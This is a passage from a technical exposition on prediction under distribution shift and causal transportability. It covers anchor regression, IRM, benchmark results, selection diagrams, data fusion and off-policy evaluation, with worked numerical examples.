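With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictors whose errors differ between environments. Suppose half the training data come from an environment where the gauge is displaced by +1, and half from one where it is displaced by −1. The best weight on the gauge is then 1/(2 + γ), which falls from a third under ordinary least squares towards zero as γ grows. Reddy and colleagues describe the method as a balance between models that use all the features and models that use only the causal ones.

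In a linear system, the solution for a given γ has the smallest worst-case error over shifts up to √γ times as strong as those in the training data, so γ = 9 covers shifts up to three times as strong. This holds even with hidden confounders and when the environments shift the target itself. But it holds only for the kinds of shift that occurred in training. If no training environment moved the gauge, a large γ does not reduce the weight on it.

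### Invariant risk minimisation

Anchor regression works with the features it receives, and its standard form is linear. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant for neural networks that compute their own features from raw inputs such as images. It looks for a feature extractor Φ and a final predictor w that solve

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best final predictor for Φ in every environment e

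Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e. If Φ included the gauge reading in its output, the best w would differ between a place with an accurate gauge and one with a displaced gauge, so the constraint should make Φ leave the reading out.

The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, which makes it very hard to apply directly. In practice, IRM fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty instead. For a predictor f it minimises

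Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. For squared error, this means the average of (prediction − outcome) × prediction is zero.

This check is much weaker than the original constraint. If the gauge is accurate in one training environment and off by 1 in the other, the only useful linear predictor with no penalty is rainfall alone, as intended. But if the gauge is off by +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, ordinary regression on the pooled data gives ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂, which has zero penalty in both. IRM then still uses the gauge, however large λ is. The original constraint would rule out this predictor because the best correction subtracts a constant in one environment and adds it in the other, which multiplying by a single number cannot do.

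Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed in 2020 that even the original constraint can fail. In their linear model, IRM can prefer a predictor that relies on spurious features, meaning those whose relation to the target varies, unless there are more environments than spurious features. For example, suppose there are two environments, and in the second someone has raised one gauge by 1 and lowered another by 1. These changes cancel in the average of the two readings, so a predictor that uses rainfall and this average is invariant across both environments, and it is more accurate than one that uses rainfall alone. It fails in a third place where only one gauge has moved. In general, if the environments differ only in how far each gauge has been moved, some combination of k gauge readings is unaffected whenever there are k or fewer environments.

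They also studied nonlinear features, and constructed a predictor that has almost no penalty and agrees with the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data. In places sufficiently unlike the training environments, which is where people would want IRM, it behaves like an ordinary model.

### When spurious correlations can be removed

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask whether a better algorithm could always succeed once the environments contain enough information. They construct datasets, with as few as two environments, in which only one combination of features is both predictive and invariant. An exhaustive search finds it from a reasonable number of records, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Any fast algorithm that came close to the right combination would also solve a sparse-recovery problem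 (finding the few relevant variables among many) that they assume is hard. That assumption resembles well-known conjectures but does not follow from them. The datasets are also specially constructed, so the result does not show that typical ones are this difficult.

Their other results concern the amount of data. In a linear model with normal variables, the number of records needed from each environment grows in proportion to

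k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of features, k the number of invariant directions among them and E the number of environments. Here γ is not anchor regression's setting but a measure of diversity, the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature. Doubling the number of environments halves the records needed from each, while doubling the diversity cuts them to a quarter. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough.

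Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones, but a few may not be enough. The formula requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction. If they differ only in their averages, this takes at least one more environment than there are spurious directions, as with the gauges. Image models compute hundreds of features, and few datasets have hundreds of environments.

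### Tests on images

In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, which uses seven collections of images to compare methods for predicting in new environments. One collection has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the test uses a style that was not in the training data. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different networks and different rules for tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested 14 methods, including IRM and ordinary training, under the same conditions. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

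Later tests have not overturned this, although some are more favourable to causal methods. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results on photographs of wild animals and on Spurious PACS, a task that involves telling urban scenes from non-urban ones. They also report that Josh Gardner and colleagues tested methods on tables of data in 2023 and got much the same results as DomainBed.

Success on one test set may not carry over to another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven datasets from other sources. One model scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. They also tracked accuracy during training and removed the part that performance on the original task could explain. The remaining gains on two test sets could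 rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. This is a reason not to judge a method by a single shift in the data, although the study covers only one task and older models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Sixteen tasks with hand-picked causes

A poor result for IRM might only mean that IRM failed to find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt avoided this problem by picking the features themselves, based on published research and, for the intensive-care tasks, a doctor's advice. They used 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and classed features as follows:

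- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them.
- Arguably causal features include all of the above, plus those with effects in both directions and those whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

In the diabetes task, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Body weight is only arguably causal, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also add weight. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

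The table describes two of the tasks. The accuracies come from Reddy and colleagues, who tuned a neural network with ordinary training and with IRM on the same data.

| | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | white respondents | US regions other than New England |
| New environment | all other racial groups | New England |
| Features in total | 25 | 23 |
| Causal | 4 | 4 |
| Arguably causal | 17 | 15 |
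| Anti-causal | 6 | 3 |
| Ordinary training, accuracy at home and in the new environment | 87.7%, 83.2% | 82.9%, 81.5% |
| IRM, accuracy at home and in the new environment | 42.5%, 43.5% | 67.9%, 60.2% |

IRM's results for income were identical in all five runs, so the network was probably predicting the same outcome for everyone. Its results for diabetes varied greatly between runs.

In all 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt found that models using every feature had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training environment and the new one. Models limited to "arguably causal" features came next, and those limited to strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models limited to causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

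Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly further with the causal features than with all features. The only clear exception was predicting deaths in hospital, where accuracy stayed stable because the causal model gave every patient the same prediction.

In theory, anti-causal features are the ones most likely to predict poorly in a new environment. Five of the tasks had such features. Models that used only these features predicted no better than a constant in the original environment, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. But adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

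Causal algorithms did no better than picking causal features by hand. Eight tasks had enough environments to test IRM and four other causal training methods, and none of these methods beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features in any of them. Causal discovery methods usually found no causes. The PC algorithm identified some in four of 14 tasks, and invariant causal prediction did so in one of six. PC picked high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, though it is more likely an effect.

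Some of the hand classifications are probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. None did significantly better than the full set, except in predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the skill being tested from the model's inputs improved accuracy at new schools. The skill is surely a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools.

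They write that their "findings don't contradict the theory". Their conclusion is that data of this kind are unlikely to satisfy its assumptions.

### Missing causes

One of those assumptions is that the features include every direct cause. The strictly causal sets do not; the one for diabetes, for example, omits body weight. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks. The table gives average accuracy for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for a neural network.

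| | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, at home | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| XGBoost, new environment | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, new environment | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |

For XGBoost, nearly all the improvement in the new environment comes from the arguably causal features, and the remaining features add only 0.3 points. For the neural network, the remaining features slightly reduce accuracy. The strict causal sets therefore did badly mainly because they left out features that may well be causes. Comparing the arguably causal features with all features is a fairer test of the theory, and the two sets perform about equally well. This still doesn't support the idea that removing non-causal features helps.

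### Hidden confounders that shift

Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on their view that most shifts come from hidden variables. In the food stamp task, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If such a confounder differs between places, the causal predictor's guarantee no longer holds. Other features can then help as proxies, which carry information about the hidden variable.

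The earlier example of a training course shows how much this can matter. Hours of training are X := H + U and later earnings are Y := X + H + N, where H is motivation, which nobody recorded. Now add a questionnaire score P := H + V. The score does not affect earnings, and earnings do not affect the score. In the first town, H, U, N and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the second town, average motivation is higher by 3. The mean squared errors are:

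| Predictor of earnings | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| X, the true effect of training | 2 | 11 |
| 1.5X, from ordinary regression on X | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 1.33X + 0.33P, from regression on both | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The predictor that uses the true effect is the worst in both towns, and by far the worst in the second. Ordinary regression does better because long hours of training are a sign of motivation, and the questionnaire improves the predictions further because it measures motivation more directly. An employment office still needs the true effect to decide how much training to offer. An extra hour of training raises earnings by 1, but both of the better predictors would lead the office to expect a larger gain.

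In simulations by Reddy and colleagues that also contained a shifting confounder, the error fell steadily as they added proxies, up to 20. They prove that adding a proxy with new information about the target increases the information the features carry about the target within each environment. They conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment as well as the invariant ones.

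Their evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker. They used mutual information to estimate how much the relation between features and target depends on the environment, and got values of around 2 for seven of the eight tasks. These estimates cannot be right, because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit of information. They asked a language model for their list of possible hidden confounders.

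One of their theorems also seems to be wrong. It implies that, when a hidden confounder shifts, the features are as informative about the target within environments as they are in the pooled data. Suppose the confounder is high in one environment and low in the other, and the features and the target both follow it closely. The pooled data then show a strong association, but there is almost none within either environment. The basic point about proxies does not depend on this theorem.

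Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation that doesn't involve confounders. If places differ only by a covariate shift, the best possible classifier in one place is also the best in every other, so there is no reason to discard any feature that helps prediction. With large samples and flexible models, ordinary training may get close to that classifier.

### Whether the benchmarks contain strong shifts

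In simulations, Nastl and Hardt shifted the target, its causes, its effects or the confounders by 0 to 10, with noise of variance 1. Using all features gave the best predictions except when the shift was strong and applied only to the target's effects.

The 16 tasks offer few opportunities for such a shift. In 11 of them, no feature is clearly an effect of the target. The environments are mostly groups of people, such as racial groups, regions or holders of different kinds of insurance, and the data for a task often come from a single survey that collected them all in the same way. The diabetes survey, for example, used the same questions for everyone, so it has no equivalent of a displaced gauge or of hospitals with different habits for ordering antibiotics.

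The tasks do contain other shifts. If a model always predicts the more common answer, its accuracy drops by 1.4 percentage points in the new environment for high blood pressure, 4.7 for diabetes and 18.4 for college completion rates. But an outcome usually becomes more or less common because its causes or its own mechanism changed, and neither change gives the causal predictor an advantage, as the rain and dam examples showed.

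Stronger disturbances do occur in practice. Nastl and Hardt describe models that Bret Nestor and colleagues trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, models that used the raw records became much less accurate. Models stayed accurate if experts had first grouped the different measurements of the same bodily quantity. In the earlier pneumonia example, sending the asthma patients home would have been another such disturbance.

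The benchmarks are therefore a fair test of how well a model transfers between populations with similar record-keeping, and there the evidence favours using every feature. They are poorly suited to testing what happens when someone changes how the data are recorded or acts on the predictions. Dropping a particular feature makes sense if there is a specific reason to expect its relationship with the target to change. Nastl and Hardt leave it to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods predict better, which seems reasonable to ask of anyone who recommends them as a default.

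### A few labelled cases from the new place

The worst-case argument assumes that nothing is known about the new place, but a few labelled cases from there are often available. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation for linear regression with plenty of data from the old place.

In one example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, and the new patients have different skin tones. One symptom is known to look different in these patients, and the other may or may not. That leaves two candidate models, one using only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. The larger model is better if the second symptom has not changed, but data from the old place cannot show whether it has. In general, if there are no hidden confounders, the best invariant set of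 features leaves out only the effects of the target whose mechanisms have changed, along with their descendants. It keeps all the other effects, which a strictly causal predictor would discard.

Kostin and colleagues prove that n labelled cases from the new place are enough to find the best candidate if its error there is lower than every other candidate's by more than about

log(number of candidates) / n

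This requires enough old data to fit each candidate well, and the distribution of the features must not differ too much between the two places. The method first discards candidates whose predictions are too far from those of a model fitted only to the new cases. If none remain, it uses that model. Otherwise it repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and discards those that are far from the combination.

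Suppose there are ten features and no causal knowledge, so all 1,024 sets of features are candidates. With 100 new cases, and ignoring constant factors, the necessary gap is 0.07. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can require a gap of about 0.26, the square root of 0.07. If causal knowledge reduces the list to two candidates, the necessary gap falls to 0.007.

A model trained from scratch on the new cases needs about d/ε of them to get within ε of the best possible error, where d is the number of features. In favourable settings, choosing between candidate models takes only about d new cases. With ten features and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 10 cases instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

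The bound cannot be improved much. Kostin and colleagues show that if the gap is below this level, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited data from the old place. But when the gap is that small, choosing the wrong candidate adds little error. Dropping the river gauge reduces the error by only 0.06 if someone displaces it by 1.5, but by 1.75 if they displace it by 3. Kostin and colleagues also prove that, in linear causal models, large changes in mechanisms produce large gaps between candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful under strong shifts, which is consistent with its poor results on the benchmarks.

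### When the target's own mechanism changes

If the target's mechanism has changed, all of the candidates may predict poorly. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) proposes a method for this case that needs features from the new place but no labels. The method relies on an effect of the target whose own mechanism has stayed the same.

In the epidemic example, anyone who knew the new prevalence of the disease could correct the old model. The prevalence can be calculated from the share of people with the symptom, without diagnosing any new cases. The symptom appears in 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, so if a share s of a new town has the symptom, the share p who are sick satisfies s = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = (s − 0.2)/0.6. If half the town has the symptom, for example, half the town must be sick.

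Goddard and Xiang make this correction separately for each value of the other features, so their method allows the target to respond to its causes differently in every environment. If the target has more than two classes, the method needs more than one stable effect. In simulations, and on data from the light tunnel of the Causal Chambers, it consistently beat the ordinary and invariance-based methods they compared it with. But the correction still fails if the disease has mutated, and the mutation may not be detectable from the unlabelled records.

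## Carrying a causal effect to a new population

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a treatment usually has to rely on a trial conducted on other patients. The trial may give the right effect for its participants, but the hospital needs the effect on its own patients, which could be larger or smaller. Researchers call this the problem of external validity, and for a long time they mostly listed reasons why a result might not carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, asked instead which assumptions would be enough to carry it over. They remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

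In the simplest setting, researchers have experimental data from one population, the source, but only observational data from another, the target. An effect is transportable if the data from both populations, together with a diagram of how the populations may differ, uniquely determine its value in the target.

### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal graph that both populations share, with an arrow from an extra variable, S, to every variable whose mechanism might differ between them. S stands for whatever makes the populations differ. If a variable has no parents, as is usually true of age, an arrow from S means that its distribution may differ.

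As with arrows, a mark means only that the mechanism may differ between the two populations, while a missing mark means we assume it is the same. If every variable has a mark, we can learn nothing about the target from the trial and have to work out the effect from the target's own records.

A set of variables Z is S-admissible if, once the arrows into the treatment are deleted, Z and the treatment together block every path from a mark to the outcome. With P for the source and P\* for the target, it follows that

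P\*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z)

so people with the same values of Z respond in the same way in both populations. A mark on the treatment itself does no harm. Doctors in two countries may have different prescribing habits, but the trial replaced those habits with a coin toss.

### Populations that differ in age

Suppose a treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points among young people and by 2 among old people. In a trial where 70% of participants are young, the average effect is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. Only 20% of the target population is young.

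In the selection diagram, age affects both who gets the treatment and who survives, the treatment affects survival, and only age has a mark. Splitting the target's outcomes by age, z, gives

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The second step uses two facts from the graph. The treatment does not change anyone's age, so P\*(z | do(x)) is P\*(z). When the treatment is assigned at random, the only path from the mark to survival runs through age, so age is S-admissible. The expected effect in the target population is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points.

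This is the adjustment formula with results from one population and weights from another. Statisticians have reweighted figures this way for over a century and call it standardisation. The diagram shows that this is valid when nothing except age makes the two populations respond differently.

### A proxy for age

Now suppose that the data from both populations include a reading score instead of age. The score has no effect on survival. In the source, all the young people have low scores and all the old people have high ones. The trial therefore shows an effect of 10 points among low scorers, who make up 70% of participants, and 2 points among high scorers. In the target, 20% of people have low scores.

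These are the same numbers as before, so it is tempting to reweight them and get 3.6 again. But suppose that the target has the same mix of ages as the source, and that its young people simply learn to read well sooner. The mark then belongs on the score, and the only path from it to survival is

mark → score ← age → survival

The score is a collider, so it blocks this path as long as we don't condition on it. The empty set is therefore S-admissible, so P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)). The effect in the new population is the same as in the trial, 7.6 points, and reweighting would give less than half of that.

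Reweighting fails because a high score means something different in the target. Of every 100 people in the target, 70 are young, but only 20 have low scores. All 20 low scorers are young, so the 80 high scorers include the other 50 young people. The average effect among the high scorers is therefore (50 × 10 + 30 × 2) / 80 = 7 points instead of 2, and the overall effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 points.

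If the target really had more old people, 3.6 would be correct. The scores and the trial results cannot distinguish the two situations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

An imperfect proxy for age biases the estimate even when the populations do differ in age. Suppose that in both populations, 80% of young people and 20% of old people have low scores. Because the score captures only part of the difference in age, reweighting by score gives an estimate of 6.3 points, while the true effect in the target population is 3.6.

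### A variable between treatment and outcome

Doctors sometimes judge a heart drug by its effect on cholesterol, since heart attacks take years to appear. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that once a trial shows cholesterol to be a good guide, companies will look for other ways to lower it, and this changes the population. Take an invented trial with these results:

| | Share with low cholesterol | Avoid a heart attack if cholesterol is low | Avoid one if it is high |
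|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| No drug | 30% | 85% | 55% |

Overall, 84% of people on the drug and 64% of the others avoid a heart attack, so the drug's effect is 20 percentage points. A few years later, other cholesterol-lowering products are common, and 60% of people who don't take the drug now have low cholesterol. Among those who take it, the share is still 80%. People also choose for themselves whether to take the drug, for unrecorded reasons that may affect their hearts, so the new records alone are not enough to determine its effect.

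The mark is on cholesterol, which is S-admissible, so the trial still shows how often people at each level avoid a heart attack. But the drug changes cholesterol, so P\*(z | do(x)) is no longer P\*(z). If the drug and cholesterol have no hidden common cause, it equals P\*(z | x), which the new records contain:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

If half the population takes the drug, 70% of people have low cholesterol. Three ways of using the trial then give three answers:

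| Method | Drug | No drug | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the trial's result, as for the reading score | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Weight by cholesterol in the whole population, as for age | 81% | 76% | 5 |
| Weight by cholesterol among people with the same treatment | 84% | 73% | 11 |

The correct answer is 11. Weighting for cholesterol the same way as for age gives people on and off the drug the same cholesterol, so it leaves out the drug's main benefit.

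The formula also assumes that cholesterol and heart attacks have no hidden common cause. If diet affects both and nobody recorded it, cholesterol is a collider between the mark and diet, and conditioning on cholesterol opens a path from the mark to heart attacks. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) gives a diagram in which such a hidden cause makes the effect impossible to transport, however large the samples.

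### When no formula exists

The smallest diagram without a formula has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden cause of both, and a mark on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, prove this with two models that agree on all the available data. In story form, half of all people carry a gene, and the carriers are exactly the people who choose the treatment. In the source, people recover if they have either the gene or the treatment but not both. The models differ only in the target. In one of them the rule is reversed, so that people recover if they have both or neither. In the other, everyone recovers. The share of people who recover is then:

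| | Source, own choice | Source, all treated | Target, own choice | Target, all treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reversed in the target | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone in the target recovers | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The first three columns are identical, and they cover everything anyone could measure without an experiment in the target. The trial shows how people respond in the source, but the mark means that people in the target may respond differently. The target's records include only treated carriers and untreated non-carriers. The trial's result would apply directly if there were no mark, and the target's records alone would give the effect if there were no hidden cause.

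The data still give bounds, as the hospital's records did without severity. Half of the people in the target already take the treatment and recover, so the recovery rate with everyone treated is between 50% and 100%. One of the two models gives 50% and the other gives 100%, so the data cannot narrow this range. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls an effect partially transportable if the diagram and the data confine it to a range narrower than 0 to 1, and gives an algorithm for computing such bounds. Bounds are enough for a decision if the worst case for one option is better than the best case for the other. Here they are not enough, because the range for treating nobody is also 50% to 100%.

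The 2013 work also contains an algorithm that determines, for any selection diagram, whether the effect can be carried over. It splits the effect into factors, one for each group of variables linked by hidden causes, then tries to compute each factor from either the target's records or the source's experiments. If it succeeds, it returns a correct formula. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that if it fails, no formula exists, because one can always construct a pair of models like those in the table.

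This result holds without any assumption about the form of the mechanisms. Pearl and Bareinboim call their analysis a worst case in this respect, because any variable might change the size of the effect. Stronger assumptions make it possible to transport effects in more cases. For example, if the treatment added the same number of points at every age, a difference in age between the populations would not matter.

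### Combining several sources

Suppose a new clinic plans to give every patient one drug, then have doctors decide whether to add a second after seeing how each patient responds. A trial elsewhere assigned both drugs at random, so it shows how patients do on each combination, but not which patients doctors would choose to receive the second. A hospital has records of such choices, but its doctors gave the first drug mainly to patients who were doing badly in ways nobody recorded. Neither source alone is enough to predict the clinic's recovery rate.

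Park and Lee derive a formula that fits this situation. Let a be the first drug, b the response, c the second drug and y recovery, with P¹ for the hospital's records and P² for the trial:

P\*(y | do(a)) = Σ P¹(c | a, b) P²(b, y | do(a, c)), added up over b and c

Suppose 60% of patients respond well to the first drug, and 90% of these recover with or without the second. Of the patients who respond badly, 70% recover with the second drug and 30% without it. The hospital's doctors give it to 80% of the patients who respond badly. The clinic should then expect 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%) = 78.8% of patients to recover. In the trial, where a coin toss decided who got the second drug, 74% recovered.

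Each source needs to match the clinic only in the part it supplies. For example, the hospital's patients can respond differently from the clinic's, as long as its doctors choose the second drug the way the clinic's doctors would. Meta-analysis, the usual way to combine studies, averages their effects. Bareinboim and Pearl object that this blurs such distinctions. They call the general problem data fusion and report a complete solution to it. Their method can sometimes find a formula using a set of sources when no smaller set would be enough.

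Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright have argued that researchers should rely less on single randomised trials and more on combining many kinds of evidence. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, agreed but complained that they had overlooked data fusion, which he described as a formal theory of how to combine such evidence.

### Tests against measured effects

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, compared transported effects with measured ones. They used two projects in which laboratories in many countries repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each hypothesis and each pair of sites, they took the full results from one site but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political views, from the other. They reweighted the first site's results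 to match the second site's participants, then calculated a range that should contain the effect measured at the second site 95% of the time.

The ranges contained it less often than that. For some hypotheses they did even worse than ranges that ignored all differences between sites, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Reweighting also did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the measured effects. The conditions were favourable, since all the sites followed the same procedures and one of the projects had invited only laboratories where the researchers expected the original finding to hold. Evidently the sites also differed in some unrecorded characteristic that affected the outcome, so a diagram that marked only the recorded characteristics would have been wrong.

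Other tests gave similar results, with one partial exception. Jin and colleagues cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences between participants explained less than 10% of the differences in effects between sites. In another set of trials, Holger Kern and colleagues found that adjusted estimates were right on average across many sites. These findings are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but a decision-maker at one site is still affected by the error there.

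Jin and colleagues suggest using the recorded differences to judge how large the unrecorded ones are likely to be. Their range for the new site is

reweighted effect ± t × s

Here t is the typical difference between the two sites' average characteristics, in standard deviations, and s is the standard deviation of what each participant contributes to the effect estimate, after removing the part that the characteristics predict. If the sites differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each characteristic, the range extends by a tenth of s on either side.

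These ranges reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than worst-case ranges. The method assumes that the sites differ in many small, accidental ways, as when laboratories all try to copy the same study. Jin and colleagues warn against using it when, for example, one study recruits students and the other recruits middle-aged people.

Few applications have been published. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 64 studies that transported an effect, 44 of them mainly about developing methods. Of the 20 that addressed a practical question, only nine had the complete data on treatment and outcomes in the target population needed to check the transported effect. *Transporting*, an overview for epidemiologists, describes the methods as straightforward to run in existing packages, so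 software is not the obstacle to applying them.

### Finding out where the marks belong

The main objection to this approach is that the selection diagram is rarely known. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that it takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, because one must also judge which mechanisms two populations share. They answer that any causal study of observational data requires similar judgements, and that the diagram at least shows which ones matter. That is a good reason to draw the diagram, but drawing it does not make it any more likely that the populations really share the mechanisms left unmarked.

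Gelman prefers to avoid the diagram, writing in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012) that he finds such problems easier to think about as multilevel models. These models treat the effect at each site as a draw from a common distribution and estimate how widely the effects vary. They can give a range for the effect at a new site without anyone specifying which mechanisms differ, but they need data from several sites, and the new one has to resemble those sites. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) presents a Bayesian method of searching for S-admissible sets when the graph is unknown.

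If the diagram is in doubt, one can also calculate how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. In the example with age, suppose the treatment is worth its side effects if it raises survival by at least 2 points. The formula gives 3.6. If the effect at each age could differ by up to d points in the target, the true effect is between 3.6 − d and 3.6 + d, so the treatment is worthwhile for any d below 1.6. If the only doubt is whether the share of young people is 10%, 40% or somewhere in between, the effect is between 2.8 and 5.2 points. Some of the studies that Manke-Reimers and colleagues reviewed used a weaker check, repeating the analysis with different sets of recorded characteristics. This cannot reveal the influence of unrecorded characteristics.

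Data can test some of the diagram's missing marks, which represent mechanisms assumed to be the same in both populations. One study in the review compared deaths in the control group of a bowel cancer trial with deaths among similarly treated patients in routine care. If the death rates still differ after reweighting, at least one of the mechanisms assumed to be shared must differ. Even if they agree, the new treatment could work differently in routine care, because the comparison includes only patients who did not receive it.

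Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*, tested an observational analysis against a trial before relying on it. The trial had found that removing the blood clot through a tube during treatment for a heart attack made no difference to deaths or further heart attacks within a year. Using Swedish patient records, they estimated one-year differences of 0.7 percentage points in deaths (confidence interval −0.7 to 2.0) and −0.2 in heart attacks (−1.3 to 1.0). They then used the same records to estimate effects over three years and in groups with too few patients in the trial. The agreement at one year is reassuring, but the intervals are wide enough that a bias of about one percentage point could go undetected, and the one-year comparison would not reveal a confounder that matters only later.

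Karlsson (2026), in *Safer causal inference*, develops tests for hidden confounding that use data from several hospitals or regions. As in the method of Nanavati and colleagues, the warning sign is that mechanisms change together, in this case the mechanisms for treatment and outcome. Hidden confounders may still be present when this pattern is absent.

The most reliable check is a new trial in the target population, but it has to be large. If about half of the patients survive, a trial needs roughly 2,450 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an effect of 3.6 percentage points from one of 7.6, using a test at the 5% level. Adding outside data to a smaller trial can make its estimate more precise, but it can also bias the estimate if the two populations differ in ways the analysis does not allow for. Karlsson proposes a way of combining trial and outside data that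 is guaranteed to do no worse than using the trial alone, even when the assumption linking the populations is false.

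## Learning decision rules from past decisions

Often nobody has run a trial of a new policy, but there are records of decisions made under an old one. Off-policy evaluation uses those records to estimate how well the new policy would do. In the invented hospital, the old policy is the doctors' habit of treating 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. The hospital might use its records to estimate how many patients would survive if doctors treated every severe case and no mild ones.

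### Three conditions

The records can answer this question if three conditions hold:

- No unmeasured confounding: the records include every variable needed to adjust for common causes of the choice and the outcome.
- Overlap: for every kind of patient, the old policy sometimes chose each action that the new one would choose.
- No interference: one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome.

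Randomising the treatment secures the first two conditions but not the third. Karlsson gives the example of vaccination, which can indirectly protect unvaccinated people. In the hospital, the treatment might take up nurses' time. Mild cases did well when few of them received it, but might do worse if all 2,000 patients needed it at once.

### Weighting the records

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to choices that were rare under the old policy. Let b(t | s) be the probability that the old policy chose treatment t for severity s, and π(t | s) the same probability under the new policy. With y = 1 for patients who survived and 0 for the rest, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is

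(1/n) Σᵢ [π(tᵢ | sᵢ) / b(tᵢ | sᵢ)] yᵢ

To evaluate a policy of treating only severe cases, the 540 treated severe patients who survived are each counted 1/0.9 times, because they also represent the tenth of severe cases that doctors left untreated. The 810 untreated mild patients who survived are also each counted 1/0.9 times, and everyone else counts as zero.

| Whom the new policy treats | Expected survivors | Survival | Standard error |
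|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 540/0.9 + 95/0.1 = 1,550 | 77.5% | 4.7 points |
| Severe cases only | 540/0.9 + 810/0.9 = 1,500 | 75% | 1.2 points |
| Mild cases only | 40/0.1 + 95/0.1 = 1,350 | 67.5% | 5.6 points |
| No one | 40/0.1 + 810/0.9 = 1,300 | 65% | 3.2 points |

Poor overlap leads to larger standard errors. The estimate for treating only severe cases is precise because that rule is close to what the doctors already did. The estimate for treating only mild cases is less precise because the doctors usually did the opposite, so it depends on 200 patients who each carry a weight of 10.

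One way to learn a policy is to estimate the value of every candidate and choose the one with the highest estimate. Here that policy is to treat everyone, but if there is only enough treatment for half of the patients, treating the severe cases is best. Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates is risky, however. If 20 policies were equally good and each estimate had an independent error of 5.6 points, the highest estimate would on average be about 10 points too high. Policies that the old decisions hardly covered have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to rank first by luck. Common remedies are to check the chosen policy on separate records or to rank policies by the lower end of their confidence intervals.

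### Doubly robust estimation

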